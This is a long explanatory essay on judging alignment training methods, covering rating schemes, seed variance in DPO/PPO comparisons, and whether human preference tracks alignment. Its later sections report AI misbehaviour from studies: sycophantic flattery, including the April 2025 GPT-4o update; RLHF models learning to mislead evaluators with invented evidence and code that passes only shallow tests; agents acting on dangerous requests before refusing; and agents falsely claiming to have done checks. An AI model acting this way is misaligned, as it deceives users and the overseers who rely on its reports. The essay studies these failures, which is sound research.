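Balduzzi and colleagues' second method, Nash averaging, gives each model a single rating by treating the choice of model as a game. Two players each choose a model, or a random mixture of models, and each player's payoff is the log-odds that their choice wins. The method finds a mixture that no other choice can beat on average, then rates every model by its average log-odds against that mixture. For the three dice, the mixture is one-third of each, and all three get the same rating.

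Nash averaging also prevents duplicates from affecting the result. If C enters the dice tournament twice, B's average win rate rises to 51.9% and A's falls to 48.1%, because B's win over C and A's loss to C now count twice. Nash averaging divides C's one-third weight between the two copies, so the ratings stay equal. This matters when a company or a paper enters several variants of one model.

The method is less useful when one model beats all the others. The mixture then consists of that model alone, so the ratings are the same as if it were a fixed baseline. Using the strongest model as the baseline worked worst in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' study. Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that a tiny change in the data can change the mixture abruptly.

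### Ratings from voting theory

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. They object that when Nash averaging also chooses weights for the tasks, it ignores most of them. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of task, it gave weight to only two, and GPT-3.5-turbo tied with GPT-4 for first place. Yet GPT-4 beat every other model on a majority of tasks, which made it the Condorcet winner.

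A voting rule can always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one, or guarantee that a model that wins on two separate sets of tasks also wins on the combined set, but no rule that always names a definite winner can do both. Lanctot and colleagues favour a rule called maximal lotteries, which avoids the conflict by returning probabilities when there is a cycle. It solves almost the same game as Nash averaging, but the payoff is the difference in votes instead of the log-odds. It also ignores duplicates and lets the evaluator decide how much each task counts.

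It ignores the size of each win, as a win rate does, and it needs results for every pair of models. With only two training methods, it would select the winner of the direct comparison.

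## Whether the training method caused the difference

A direct comparison can show that one saved model beats another, and testing on more prompts makes that result more certain. But each model comes from a single training run, and a paper about a training method has to show that the method would align models better than the alternative if other people used it. Supporting that claim requires more training runs that differ only in the method.

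### Two checkpoints or two methods

Chance plays a part in training. The training seed usually sets the order of the data and the starting values of any new parameters, so two runs of the same method produce two different checkpoints. Suppose that this alone moves a model's win rate up or down with a standard deviation of σ. If researchers train k models with each method and compare them on n prompts, the standard error of the average win rate, p, is roughly:

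standard error = √( 2σ²/k + p(1 − p)/n )

The 2 is there because both methods' runs vary. The number of prompts affects only the second term. Here is how a 55% win rate looks as evidence about the methods if σ is 2 points:

| Runs per method | Prompts | Standard error | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 3.3 points | 1.5 |
| 1 | 8,050 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 805 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 8,050 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

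The result in the first row is highly significant as evidence that the two checkpoints differ, at 2.9 standard errors, but it falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96 as evidence that the training methods differ, and no number of extra prompts would raise it to that threshold.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares two reward objectives for reinforcement learning, with three seeds each, on a measure it calls behavioural dependence. The runs with the first objective scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant, but one had the opposite sign. A paper with a single run could have reported an effect in either direction with a small p-value.

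### DPO against PPO

The long argument over DPO and PPO shows how hard it is to credit a win to a method. These are the main direct comparisons from two studies:

| | 2023 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarizing Reddit posts | Dialogue |
| Starting model | GPT-J after SFT | Llama 2 7B |
| Judge | People | GPT-4 |
| Result | DPO wins 58% | PPO wins 56% |

In the 2023 study, the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues started DPO and PPO from the same SFT model. They tuned PPO further than the standard version but hardly tuned DPO's main setting, so unequal tuning probably doesn't explain DPO's lead on summaries. The data differed slightly because PPO also used extra prompts without preference labels.

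Their dialogue experiment was a weaker test. They used a PPO model that someone else had published rather than training their own, and could not find a prompt or temperature at which it beat an untuned base model. DPO's success on that task is therefore poor evidence against PPO.

In the 2024 study, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues), GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's responses in 42% of comparisons and the DPO model's in 30%, with 28% ties. The task, starting model and judge all differ from the 2023 study, so the two results alone cannot show why the winner changed.

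Xu and colleagues also changed one part of PPO at a time. On introductory programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter SFT model solved 38.6%, and basic PPO training reduced this to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal within each batch raised it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model (the one that PPO penalizes the trained model for departing from) raised it to 44.4%. An iterative version of DPO scored 34.2%, beating basic PPO by 16 points but losing to the tuned version by 10.

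Tuning matters much less in the dialogue results. A separate reward model gave basic PPO a score of 0.706, tuned PPO 0.718, and DPO 0.611. If that reward model is reliable, PPO would have won the dialogue comparison even without tuning.

DPO's results depended heavily on its starting model and data. In a safety experiment, a DPO model gave safe responses 55.4% of the time. The figure rose to 71.8% when training began from a model that had already learned from safe examples, and to 95.8% when the researchers also removed pairs in which both responses were safe or both unsafe. PPO reached 99.5% from the original starting model, and its model was much more helpful than the safer DPO model. Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's problem to a mismatch between the responses in the training data and those the model would write. PPO depends less on the responses in the data because it generates new ones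 during training.

Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* describes another 2024 project, in which its author and his colleagues kept the data the same and switched from DPO to PPO, raising their score by 1.2 points. These later experiments make a fairly good case for PPO, but its advantage ranges from about one point to more than ten. Across all of the evidence, neither method is consistently better.

### What has to be equal

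Several differences between two experiments can produce a win without any difference in the method. In each row below, the researchers kept the method and changed something else:

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO's starting model | Safe responses | 55.4% | 71.8% |
| DPO's preference data | Safe responses | 71.8% | 95.8% |
| PPO's tuning | Programming problems solved | 18.0% | 44.4% |
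| ASFT's tuning | Win rate on summaries | about 44% | 87.2% |
| A PPO model's temperature (0 to 1) | Win rate against itself at temperature 0 | 50% | 17% |

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) added one adjustable setting to the formula for ASFT, a relative of DPO. Tuning that setting raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points. DPO scored 91.2% on the same task. A paper that compared DPO with the untuned ASFT would have reported a large advantage for DPO, most of which was due to tuning.

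*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) keeps DPO's training procedure fixed and varies the preference data. A smaller, selected mixture led to better results than larger individual datasets. A paper that introduces a new method together with a new dataset therefore needs a baseline in which the old method is trained on the new data.

PPO and DPO use different amounts of compute even when both train for the same number of passes through the data. In the experiments for *A Long Way to Go* (2023), training the reward model took one to six hours, and a PPO run then took 12 to 18 hours. DPO needs no reward model and generates no responses during training. A PPO win at equal data therefore does not show that PPO would win at equal compute, and a team with a limited budget will care more about the equal-compute comparison.

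**Tuning effort.** Suppose all settings of two methods are equally good, but chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. If researchers try three settings of the old method and 24 of the new one and report the best of each, the new method will lead by about 2.2 points on average. *Pre-DPO* (2025) describes a more even search, which works out to 15 runs for DPO and 20 for a variant called SimPO.

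Using identical settings is not a solution either, because the same number can mean different things in different methods. DPO has a setting, β, that is supposed to control how far the trained model may move from its starting model, with smaller values allowing more movement. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that β also changes the size of each training step. If Δ is how much training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses, the gradient of DPO's loss is:

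∂L/∂Δ = −β / (1 + e^(βΔ))

At the start Δ is zero, so the gradient is −β/2. Halving β therefore halves the first step under plain gradient descent. In runs with five seeds, a β of 0.002 moved the model further than a β of 0.01, as expected, but much smaller values hardly moved it. Common optimizers such as AdamW partly hide this effect. Two methods with the same learning rate may still train at very different speeds.

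**Sampling temperature.** The last row of the table compares a model with itself, so temperature accounts for the whole difference. Rafailov and colleagues accounted for this by testing each method over a range of temperatures. Their 58% result compares DPO at 0.25 with PPO at 0, its best temperature. This is a fair comparison of the methods as a careful user would run them, but not of the methods at the same temperature.

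Picking the best of many checkpoints inflates a score, so both methods need the same rule for choosing one, such as always using the final checkpoint.

**Response length.** Unlike the other items, length may have been changed by the training method itself. If A's training makes responses longer and judges prefer them for that reason, A did cause the win, but it may not have caused an improvement. But limiting one model to shorter outputs than the other would make the comparison unfair. In the DPO paper, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time when asked which was better, and 54% when the question also mentioned conciseness. That seven-point difference is larger than the four-point gap between the methods' published win rates against reference summaries.

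### What remains under equal conditions

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight methods, trying at least 24 combinations of settings for each. On the summarization task, seven of the eight had win rates between 90% and 93%. On Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO won 19.0% of comparisons and the three methods most similar to it won 19.1% to 21.5%, with margins of error of about two points. They conclude that many advantages reported in earlier papers disappear when the methods are tuned equally.

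Part of an earlier gap came from the order of training. ORPO, another of the eight methods, originally combined SFT and preference training in one stage and had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval. When the researchers moved SFT into a separate first stage, as DPO does, ORPO's win rate rose to 24.1%, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

Some differences remained. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the four methods that compare a preferred response with a rejected one did better than the four that score each response separately. This grouping gave the most extreme result of the 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four, so the p-value is 0.014. The pattern was unclear on a 3-billion-parameter model.

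Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and tested them on school mathematics problems. After a correction for multiple comparisons, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO. This includes ORPO, which averaged 53.9%, about four points above DPO's 49.8%. Li summarizes the effect of changing the formula as about one point, which seems too low given this result. With only five runs per method, the study may have missed real differences.

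SimPO was significantly worse than DPO, by 11.5 points, but its settings may be the reason. Li lists a single β of 0.1, while *Pre-DPO* searched values of 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. If Li also used 0.1 for SimPO, the two methods had the same β, but SimPO was not fairly tuned.

Model size also changed the ranking of the methods. SimPO was 16 points behind SFT at 1.5 billion parameters and 9 points ahead at 7 billion, so results at one size are weak evidence about another. This also limits the benchmark in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), which by Li's count covers 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs but only one model size.

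### How much the seed matters

The table below compares the gap between two methods with the standard deviation between seeds. The rows come, in order, from Li's experiment, *Why2Speak*, *PRIOR* (2026), *CaveBench* (2026) and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026). All the results are accuracy or similar scores rather than win rates, multiplied by 100 where necessary.

| Comparison | Seeds each | Gap | Standard deviations |
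|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | 5 | 4.1 | 0.6 and 2.3 |
| Two reward objectives | 3 | 5.6 | 2.4 and 9.1 |
| Two sets of fine-tuning data | 3 | 2.1 | 0.2 and 1.1 |
| SimPO and KTO (another relative of DPO) | 2 | 8.2 | 0 and 1.8 |
| Correct and AI-written answer keys | 6 | 18.5 | 0.3 and 2.6 |

The spread is often one to three points, which is as large as many of the gains that papers report. In the last row, the worst run with correct keys beat the best run with AI-written ones by 14 points, so the difference is clear without a statistical test. The third row is less clear. One set of data won in all three runs, but the p-value is about 0.03 with a t-test that assumes both sets have the same spread between seeds and about 0.07 with one that does not.

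A small number of seeds also gives a poor estimate of the spread. Li measured DPO's standard deviation twice at the same model size and got 0.6 points from three seeds and 2.3 from five. Researchers can't safely borrow a figure from another paper either. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeats five training procedures on three models, and the typical standard deviation ranged from 0.012 to 0.076.

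A reported spread of zero can be a sign that runs were duplicates. Li discovered that a bug in the software for distributing data had made runs with different seeds identical. The published standard deviations for DPO and SimPO at 7 billion parameters are both 0.0, so each result probably amounts to a single run.

Repeated runs are rarer for win rates, but *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) used four seeds at each of three model sizes and measured win rates against human-written summaries. The results that began the dispute over DPO and PPO do not include the spread between seeds. Li also criticizes an earlier comparison of DPO variants for using only one run of each.

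*The learner who does not learn* (2026) acknowledges that one run per condition cannot separate small differences from chance. Its main finding rests on a large difference, since the trained tutoring models failed in 100% of cases at every setting. One run can be enough for an effect that large, but most claims about win rates involve much smaller effects.

### Designing a fair test of two methods

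A convincing test uses matched runs. For each seed, researchers train two copies of the same starting model, one with each method, on the same data in the same order, and compare the results directly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) matches runs this way and calculates DPO's gain over SFT within each of five seeds. The variation in gains across seeds was much smaller than the average gain, so a lucky run is an unlikely explanation.

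The analysis should treat each pair of runs as one observation. Suppose that five matched pairs, compared on 805 prompts each, give method A win rates of 57%, 52%, 55%, 49% and 56%. The average is 53.8%, and there are two ways to calculate its 95% interval:

| Unit of analysis | Calculation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 53.8 ± 1.96 × 0.79 | 52.3% to 55.3% |
| Pair of runs | 53.8 ± 2.78 × 1.46 | 49.7% to 57.9% |

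The first calculation treats the 4,025 verdicts as independent, and a researcher relying on it would declare A the winner. The second uses the standard deviation of the five win rates (3.3 points) divided by √5, with a larger multiplier because that deviation is estimated from only five values. Under the second calculation, the methods could still be equal. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) follows this rule and never counts resampled test results as additional training runs. All five pairs answered the same prompts, so a claim about new prompts must also include the sampling error from the earlier formula.

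The number of runs limits how strong the evidence can be. With three unmatched runs per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups, so a two-sided permutation test cannot give a p-value below 0.10. With six runs per method, the minimum is about 0.002. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* added three seeds after the first three for a similar reason. Adding runs after seeing the results would raise the risk of a false positive in a closer comparison, but the paper's gap was too large for this to matter.

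To choose the number of runs in advance, researchers can use the usual power formula with the standard deviation between seeds, σ, and the gain they want to detect, Δ:

runs per method ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this formula to a σ of 5 points. Detecting a five-point gain then takes 16 runs per method, a three-point gain 44 and a two-point gain about 99. The number is 16 whenever the gain equals σ, so a two-point gain would take only 16 if σ were 2 points. Variation between checkpoints of a single run cannot replace σ, because those checkpoints share a seed. Matching reduces the number of runs needed if the two models in a pair tend to do well or badly together.

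Researchers should also decide before training begins what range of settings, how many trials and how much total compute each method gets for tuning. They can choose the best settings on one set of prompts, then retrain models with both methods using new seeds and report results on another set. Without new seeds, a setting chosen because of a lucky run would keep that advantage in the final comparison.

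All this is expensive, so a team may run the seeds on a small model and train the large one only once. That gives a reasonable estimate of the method's effect at the small size. But in Li's experiments SimPO moved from last place to first as model size increased, so the method that wins at the small size may not win at the larger one.

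## Whether the preferred model is the better aligned one

Even a fair test with a good judge shows only which training method produces responses that people prefer. To conclude that this method also aligns models better, a reader has to accept the last of the six premises, which is that the qualities people prefer are the ones that make a model honest, safe and faithful to people's intentions.

### The case for the premise

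Doing what users intend is part of alignment, and users are usually the best authority on what they intended. Nobody can list everything that makes a good letter of condolence, but most people can tell which of two letters they would rather send. Their choice reveals something about their values that they might struggle to explain. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) accordingly made learning from human feedback central to the company's plans. The plans also included building AI that helps people evaluate AI, which suggests that OpenAI did not expect unaided human judgment to be enough.

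Researchers can also give judges a written standard of honesty or harmlessness and ask which response meets it better, rather than which one they prefer. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a language model compare pairs of responses according to written principles, and used its verdicts to train another model. Human raters found the trained model less harmful than models of similar helpfulness that had learned from human labels. A win rate from a judge who applies such a standard is much closer to a measure of alignment than one from a judge who picks a favourite.

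Evaluators can also score responses individually against a written standard, instead of comparing them in pairs. OpenAI does this with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly lower, at 87%.

Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of good behaviour go together. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation and acceptance of human correction. A factor analysis, which looks for what a set of scores have in common, found a general factor that explained a substantial part of the differences between models. Evidence that a model is more honest is therefore some evidence that it is safer in other ways. This supports the premise only if the qualities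 that win votes also go together with good behaviour.

### How the two can come apart

Judges without the relevant expertise can miss errors in a fluent answer. If such errors were equally common in good-looking and bad-looking answers, they would only add noise. But training on preferences directly rewards looking good, while it rewards being right only as far as judges can check. This difference matters more when a developer optimizes harder.

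Some faults are attractive. People tend to like agreement, reassurance and certainty, even when the accurate answer is unwelcome or uncertain.

Others are invisible in a single response. Praising a poor business plan once may do no harm, but praising it throughout months of planning may do a lot. The final message from an AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, may also give the wrong impression of what happened. In December 2026 Arena tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 735 dangerous requests selected from 180,000 real conversations. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix, in 29.5% of cases models took an action before refusing. A judge who saw only the refusal would have considered the model safe.

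The person who votes may also want something that harms other people. On Arena, the voter is whoever wrote the prompt. Someone who asks for help with a scam will probably prefer the model that helps, and that vote rewards the less aligned response. In Arena's safety test, models went along with the dangerous request in about 15% of runs on average, and in 18.9% of runs when the request involved a scam.

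Finally, people disagree about what a good response is, so which model is preferred depends on whom researchers ask. For the CoVal dataset, OpenAI had members of the public help write criteria for judging responses to contested questions. Different groups of people, and different ways of combining their views, led to different criteria and different scores for the same models. OpenAI presents the dataset as a way to measure such disagreements, not to find a single correct answer. A large majority on Arena does not settle these disagreements either, since a majority can prefer a response that treats a minority unfairly.

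These objections show that preference and alignment can differ. How often they do, and by how much, is an empirical question.

### Flattery

The best-known experiments are in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true, and all five chatbots tested did this. For example, they praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it, and they often abandoned a correct answer when the user asked whether they were sure.

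To find out whether human preferences were partly responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset that Anthropic had used to train models. GPT-4 labelled each response for features such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that people would prefer a response, holding the other features constant. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors, raising the probability by up to about six percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful responses.

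In another experiment, users stated common misconceptions, and both human judges and the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 compared a sycophantic reply with a correct one. When the correct reply gave no explanation, the reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 95% of the time. Adding a helpful explanation made the correct reply win much more often, but the reward model still favored the sycophantic reply almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human judges chose the correct reply more often than the reward model did, though they too became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

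Six percentage points may not sound like much, but training can turn a weak preference into a near-constant habit. The objective that RLHF and DPO share has this solution:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(r / β)

Here r is the reward for a response, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose that the starting model agrees with users half the time, and that judges prefer agreement 56% of the time when everything else is equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward is:

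ln(0.56 / 0.44) = 0.24

With a β of 0.1, which is a common setting, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^2.4, or about 11. The trained model will then agree with users 92% of the time. Yet its win rate against the starting model will be only:

50% + 6% × (0.92 × 0.50 − 0.08 × 0.50) = 52.5%

A reader would see a small improvement and no sign that the model had nearly stopped contradicting people. Real training rarely reaches the exact solution, and other rewards may counteract this effect. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but that the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human preferences are only part of the explanation.

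A later study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), measured effects on the users themselves. It found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants, some people discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model and others with a less sycophantic one. Those with the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they also rated its responses as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

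This is stronger evidence against the premise than a count of flattering answers, because the participants preferred the model that had the worse effect on them. A win rate based on their ratings would have favored that model even though it was worse for users' relationships. The experiments measured what people intended to do rather than what they later did, so the size of the practical harm is less certain.

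### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model used by hundreds of millions of people. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model extravagantly praising bad ideas. OpenAI found that it was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

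In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that, together, the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make the problem worse.

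Before the release, the model's results looked good both on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small share of users given the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test that specifically measured sycophancy, so it had to weigh these impressions against the positive results. It decided to release the model, and later called this the wrong decision.

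OpenAI did not publish a pairwise win rate for the update, and an A/B test differs from one because it compares different users' reactions to different prompts. But both methods measure whether people like one model's responses more than another's. A larger A/B test would have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the new model, but the problem was that they did like it. OpenAI later promised to treat behaviour such as deception and hallucination as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

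The case is limited evidence about training methods because several things changed at once, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up ratings. Users' first reactions were a poor guide, but within a few days they had enough experience with the model to judge it well and turned against it. This suggests that asking people again after a week might have caught the problem.

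### Wrong answers that pass inspection

Anyone who looks for flattery can see it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined errors that are difficult to spot. The researchers used RLHF to train models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, both of which have right answers. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct.

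After training, the evaluators approved more of the models' answers, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as right, rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programming problems. If half of a model's answers are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point rise in this rate increases overall approval by 12 points with no increase in correct answers.

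Wen and colleagues found that the models had become more convincing on the reading questions by learning to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for wrong conclusions. The models' programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that evaluators tried, but still failed on other inputs. The researchers had rewarded the models for approval without training them to deceive anyone, and on difficult questions the models could gain approval more easily by sounding right.

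The evaluators judged one answer at a time instead of choosing between two, and they worked under time pressure. More time, or a second answer that exposed the error, might have helped them. But Arena's voters may spend even less time, and both responses may contain errors that only an expert would find. The models were small by current standards. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but people now give them more difficult problems, where mistakes are harder to spot.

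In Arena's December 2026 safety test, models that began by using a tool eventually complied with the dangerous request 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for models that began by responding in words. This is only an association, since a model that is going to refuse has little reason to use a tool. But it implies that evaluators can learn a good deal from a record of a model's actions that they may not learn from its final text.

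### Style and the Llama 4 leaderboard entry

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, even though LLM judges can check some facts that people cannot. The paper compared the judges' preferences with 19 existing benchmarks, which together contain more than 150,000 examples.

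The researchers also asked the judges to grade each response separately for correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style. The style grade tracked the overall verdict most closely, while safety and correctness counted for much less. This weakens the argument that a written standard solves the problem, because the judges were given the criteria and still chose their own weights.

In a follow-up, *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) calculated how much of a judge's overall verdict on Arena-Hard its own grades on the stated criteria could explain. For one judge, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the grades left more than 90% of the variation unexplained. Most correlations between grades for supposedly different criteria were also above 0.93. The grades from a judge like this all reflect a single general impression, so its "correctness" grade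 is not separate evidence that a response is correct.

Neither study rules out written standards in general. Zhao and colleagues' judges chose the more complete answer nearly every time once a separate step had removed the presentation. But the results show that researchers need to check whether a judge is applying the standard, for example by giving it pairs of answers that differ only in honesty.

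Human voters respond to style too, as the release of Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025 showed. Meta announced that a version of its Maverick model had scored 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place, but the version people could download was a different one. Many of the tested version's answers were long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customized model "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena also tightened its policies and released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head comparisons for the public to examine. When it added the downloadable version, that model ranked about 32nd.

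The two models came from the same developer and had the same name, yet ranked some 30 places apart. Part of that difference may have been real improvement in conversation, and selection probably contributed too, since Meta had tested 27 variants in the month before the launch. A chatty style also doesn't make a model dishonest. But the case shows that a developer can raise its ranking a long way by optimizing for votes, and the ranking is then weak evidence of whether the model has improved in ways that voters cannot see.

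### Arena's factuality study

Arena has since measured one of those hidden qualities, the accuracy of the models' statements. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines accuracy with votes. The ranking was based on more than two million claims from about 130,000 comparisons of ordinary chatbots and 40,000 of chatbots with web search.

The scoring starts by splitting each response into individual claims. Arena keeps only those that are objective and that a web search could verify, so it would check a statement about the president's age but not about whether the president is doing a good job. AI agents search for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified answers. If t_A and t_B are the average probabilities for the two responses, A's factuality result is:

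f = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

The result is 0.5 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The constant T determines how quickly it rises. Arena chose T so that the factuality results vary about as much as human votes do.

A modified Bradley-Terry model then gives each system the strength score that best fits both kinds of result. It minimizes:

(1 − w) × error in predicting votes + w × error in predicting factuality results

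The factuality weight, w, is 25% by default, and users can change it.

#### Why a refusal can count as factual

A response with no checkable claims has no average, so Arena needs separate rules for it:

| Checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| In both responses | Depends on the gap between their averages |
| In one response, and mostly true | Tie |
| In one response, and mostly false | Loss for the response with the claims |
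| In neither | Not counted |

A refusal can therefore tie or win but never lose. If a model refused every request, and its opponents' claims were mostly false in 10% of the counted comparisons, it would win those comparisons and tie the rest, for a score of 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 50% = 55%.

Arena's reason is that this part of the score should capture only the harm of confident false statements. It relies on the votes to penalize unhelpfulness. This is sensible for a combined ranking, but the factuality score alone does not measure honesty either, because a model that knows the answer and withholds it makes no false claims.

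Averaging also means that a response with 19 true claims and one false one, which scores about 95%, loses to a response whose only claim is true. Whether the longer response is worse depends on what the false claim was and whether the user relied on it.

#### What the study found

About 87% of the claims made by ordinary chatbots were true, compared with 89% for chatbots with web search. Ordinary chatbots made an average of five checkable claims per response. If errors were independent, a response with five claims would contain at least one false claim about half the time (1 − 0.87⁵). Errors probably cluster in certain responses, which would lower that figure, but voters must still have regularly chosen between answers that contained mistakes.

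Across models, Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, and described the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning almost unrelated. It did not give a coefficient. If both scores follow normal curves and r is the correlation between them, the chance that the more preferred of two randomly chosen models is also the more factual is:

50% + arcsin(r) / π

A correlation of 0.2 would make this about 56%, hardly better than a coin toss, while one of 0.9 would make it 86%.

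Most of the models that people liked best lost points as the weight on factuality increased. This decline shows that a lead in votes overstates a lead in factuality. It doesn't show that popular models are less truthful than others, because a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality would also produce it. With a correlation of 0.2, a model two standard deviations above average in preference would be only 0.4 standard deviations above average in factuality. Its combined score would fall as factuality gained weight, even though it was more truthful than the typical model.

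Comparisons between one company's models are more relevant to claims about progress. Votes for nearly every developer's models had risen over time, but OpenAI was the only one whose flagship models had also steadily become more factual. Google's most factual models were still the older Gemini 2.5 series, and Grok 4.1 was much less factual than the earlier Grok 4. A developer that looked only at win rates would have counted both changes as improvements.

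The study covers only one part of alignment, and AI agents checked the claims. The agents will mark a false claim as true if they share the misconception with the models they check, or if the web repeats it. Still, Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts.

### Evidence that preference training can improve honesty and safety

A model that wins more votes can also be more truthful. InstructGPT, which people preferred to GPT-3 by a wide margin, also made up information about half as often. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in *Llama 2*. After fine-tuning, their 70-billion-parameter model's share of truthful and informative answers rose from 50% to 64% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On another test, the share of its outputs that were toxic fell from about 25% to nearly zero.

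However, Meta collected separate judgments of helpfulness and safety rather than relying on general preference alone, and trained a reward model on each, because the two sometimes conflict. The gains also include the effect of supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the preference data contributed.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) is a cleaner test. The researchers generated pairs of responses, used automatic estimates of factual accuracy to decide which was better, and trained models on the pairs with DPO. The rate of factual errors was 58% lower than that of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model in biographies and 40% lower in answers to medical questions. The same training method might have amplified flattery if the better response had been chosen on a different basis.

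Results for general preference data are less encouraging, because training on them can improve some aspects of alignment while worsening others. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) used both PPO and DPO to train several small models on a widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores on tests of moral judgment rose by about 31% on average, but truthfulness fell by about 25% and stereotyping increased. Toxicity barely changed. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might respond differently.

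These experiments suggest that preference training improves what the judges can recognize and have been told to reward. A win rate is reasonable evidence of harmlessness when the judges picked the less harmful response to dangerous requests, and of accuracy when they checked the facts. It is weak evidence of either when they picked whichever answer they liked on everyday prompts.

### What developers now measure

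Arena, which built its business on votes, now publishes several rankings that rely less on them or don't use them at all. Votes still make up 75% of the default score in its factuality ranking. The Alignment Index, from October 2026, is instead based on how agents behaved in about 90,000 real sessions. Chat replies leave out much of what matters in such sessions. In an earlier sample of 128,244 sessions, Arena found that agents used at least one tool in 75.6% and ran commands on a computer in 41.1%.

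Arena listed GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring of the 27 models in its index, and found that alignment was improving from one generation to the next. But even the best models sometimes claimed to have done checks they had never done. A user who believed such a claim would probably have been pleased with the response, so a vote would have counted the failure in the model's favour.

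Votes for newer models have generally risen as well, so preference and alignment may go together across model generations. That is not much help to a researcher comparing two versions of the same model, because newer generations differ from older ones in capability, data and safety training, any of which could have improved both scores.

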